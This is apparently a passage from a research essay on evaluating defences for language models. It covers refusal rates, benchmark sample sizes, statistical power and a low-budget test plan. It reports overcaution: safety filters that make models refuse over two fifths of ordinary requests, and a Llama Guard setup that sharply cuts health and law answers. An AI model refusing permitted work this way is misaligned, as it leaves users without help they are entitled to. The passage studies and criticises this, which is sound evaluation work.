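| Mistral-7B | 0.4 / 2.0 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 80.8 / 67.7 |

With the perplexity filter, all six models in the study refused 43% to 45% of ordinary requests but only 12% to 20% of the XSTest prompts. This is probably because XSTest consists of short, well-formed questions, while real messages are less tidy. With Self-Defend, the refusal rate was usually higher on XSTest than on ordinary requests, so neither test can replace the other. The perplexity filter results contradict Zhang and colleagues' own conclusion that over-refusal is consistently worse on XSTest.

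The accuracy tests also failed to detect the filter's refusals. For the three models with published accuracy results, scores on GSM8K and three MMLU-Pro subjects did not change. Zhang and colleagues recommend simple filters like this one as often the safest default for general assistants, largely because they preserve accuracy with little overhead. But an assistant that refuses more than two fifths of ordinary requests would be a poor default. These defences don't change a model's weights, so the refusal rates aren't evidence about fine-tuning methods, but the same combination of tests could also miss over-refusal caused by fine-tuning.

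Researchers should count full and partial refusals separately, with every reply in exactly one category. In the same study, the Phi model with another defence had a full-refusal rate of 40.2% and a partial-refusal rate of 70.9% on ordinary requests. These add up to more than 100%, so the partial figure must include some full refusals. For other models the two categories seem to be separate, so the partial rates can't be compared across models.

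### How many questions does it take?

Many published tests are too small to detect the losses that matter. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

TamperBench's MMLU-Pro sample has 560 questions. At 45% accuracy, the margin of error is about four points either way, which is small enough to detect TAR's 27-point loss but too large to detect a two-point loss.

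To plan a test, a researcher chooses the smallest loss d worth detecting and how often the test should detect it. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection (the test's power), comparing two models on separate sets of questions requires

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

questions for each model. For a two-point drop from about 70%, that is 7.84 × 0.42 / 0.0004, or about 8,200 questions.

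Giving both models the same questions makes the test far more efficient, because questions that both get right or both get wrong tell us nothing about which is better. If q is the share of questions that only one of them gets right, the number needed is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / d²

If the two models disagree on 10% of the questions (q = 10%), about 2,000 questions are enough to detect a two-point loss. The protected model would fail about 120 questions that the plain model gets right, and the plain model would fail about 80 that the protected model gets right. The difference of 40 is 2.8 times its standard error of about 14. If the models disagreed on 20% of the questions, the test would need about 4,000. Researchers usually give both models the same questions, but they often publish only the two totals, so readers can't do the paired calculation.

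The table shows the smallest loss that some common tests can detect with 80% power, assuming accuracy near 70% and disagreement on 10% of the questions.

| Test | Questions | Separate questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 14.2 points | 6.9 points |
| ARC, as used in the Safe LoRA retest | 389 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| IFEval | 541 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, TamperBench sample | 560 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
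| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, full test | about 12,000 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

A small test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that a method doesn't reduce capability. Suppose two models get the same score on 560 questions and disagree on 10% of them. The margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 2.6 points, so the protected model could be that much worse. A researcher who wants to claim that a method lowers the score by less than two points should state that limit in advance and show that the whole margin of error falls within it. Showing this takes about 2,000 questions if the method causes no loss.

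Adding test questions doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of one point across seeds. With one run of each kind, the difference between the plain and protected models has a standard error of 1.4 points from this source alone, so a two-point loss would be hard to tell from chance. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to about 0.6. The cost of a repair made after fine-tuning is easier to measure because the researcher can compare each trained model with its own repaired version, which cancels much of the variation.

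Testing many abilities also produces more false alarms. With ten independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference when nothing has changed. Researchers should name the most important measures beforehand and confirm any surprising loss on new questions.

### Would one broad benchmark be enough?

One objection to such a long list is that abilities tend to decline together, so a broad exam like MMLU-Pro could stand in for the rest. The best evidence for this is in *TamperBench*, where large drops on MMLU-Pro usually came with large drops on four other tests.

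That finding rests on only 28 of the 48 combinations of models and attacks. The lowest of the four rates, 79%, corresponds to 22 of those 28, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, did not follow MMLU-Pro at all. For five other tests, including conversation, mathematics and coding, the rank correlation with MMLU-Pro was between 0.46 and 0.69. Squared, these correlations mean that changes in MMLU-Pro account for about 21% to 48% of the variation in how the five tests rank the same changes. TamperBench advises that a combination of tests is the most reliable.

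The published percentages also leave out the other 20 combinations, in which MMLU-Pro scores fell by less than 10% and losses in other capabilities would be easiest to miss. The correlation between changes in MMLU-Pro scores and changes in harmfulness was only −0.39, so capability scores can't replace safety scores.

Even within a single exam, the average score can hide large losses in some subjects. When Zhang and colleagues added Llama Guard to Llama-3.1-8B to check its answers, accuracy on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions stayed at 48%. But accuracy fell from 53% to 15% on health questions and from 31% to 9% on law questions, perhaps because the filter treated medical and legal answers as risky advice. Researchers who use a broad exam should therefore report each subject's score separately.

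### A version for small budgets

A research group with little computing power could test one model on one realistic task. It could leave out the plain model with ordinary settings and keep the aligned model, the tuned plain model and three strengths of protection. With three seeds for each fine-tuned version, that makes 13 models. Six training runs would usually be enough to test a repair made after fine-tuning: four to choose a learning rate and two to repeat the best one with new seeds. The group should apply the repair to all four of the initial runs. If the repair worked best at a different learning rate, the group would need two more runs at that rate.

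Each model would answer about 5,000 prompts:

- 1,000 new examples of the task
- 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with the probability of each answer option recorded so that the same questions also measure calibration
- IFEval's 541 instructions
- XSTest's 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts
- 500 ordinary user requests
- SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests

A judge can use the replies to the ordinary requests to count refusals, flag replies that don't address the request, and compare the writing of the plain and protected models side by side without knowing which model wrote which reply. Coding tests could wait unless customers need the model to code.

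With only three seeds, this version could easily miss a loss of one or two points, but it should still detect failures as large as the worst in published experiments, such as T-Vaccine's collapse on MMLU-Pro. Someone should read about 50 replies from each version of the model before trusting the totals. That would be enough to notice one-word answers to safety prompts or answers copied from the examples in the prompt.
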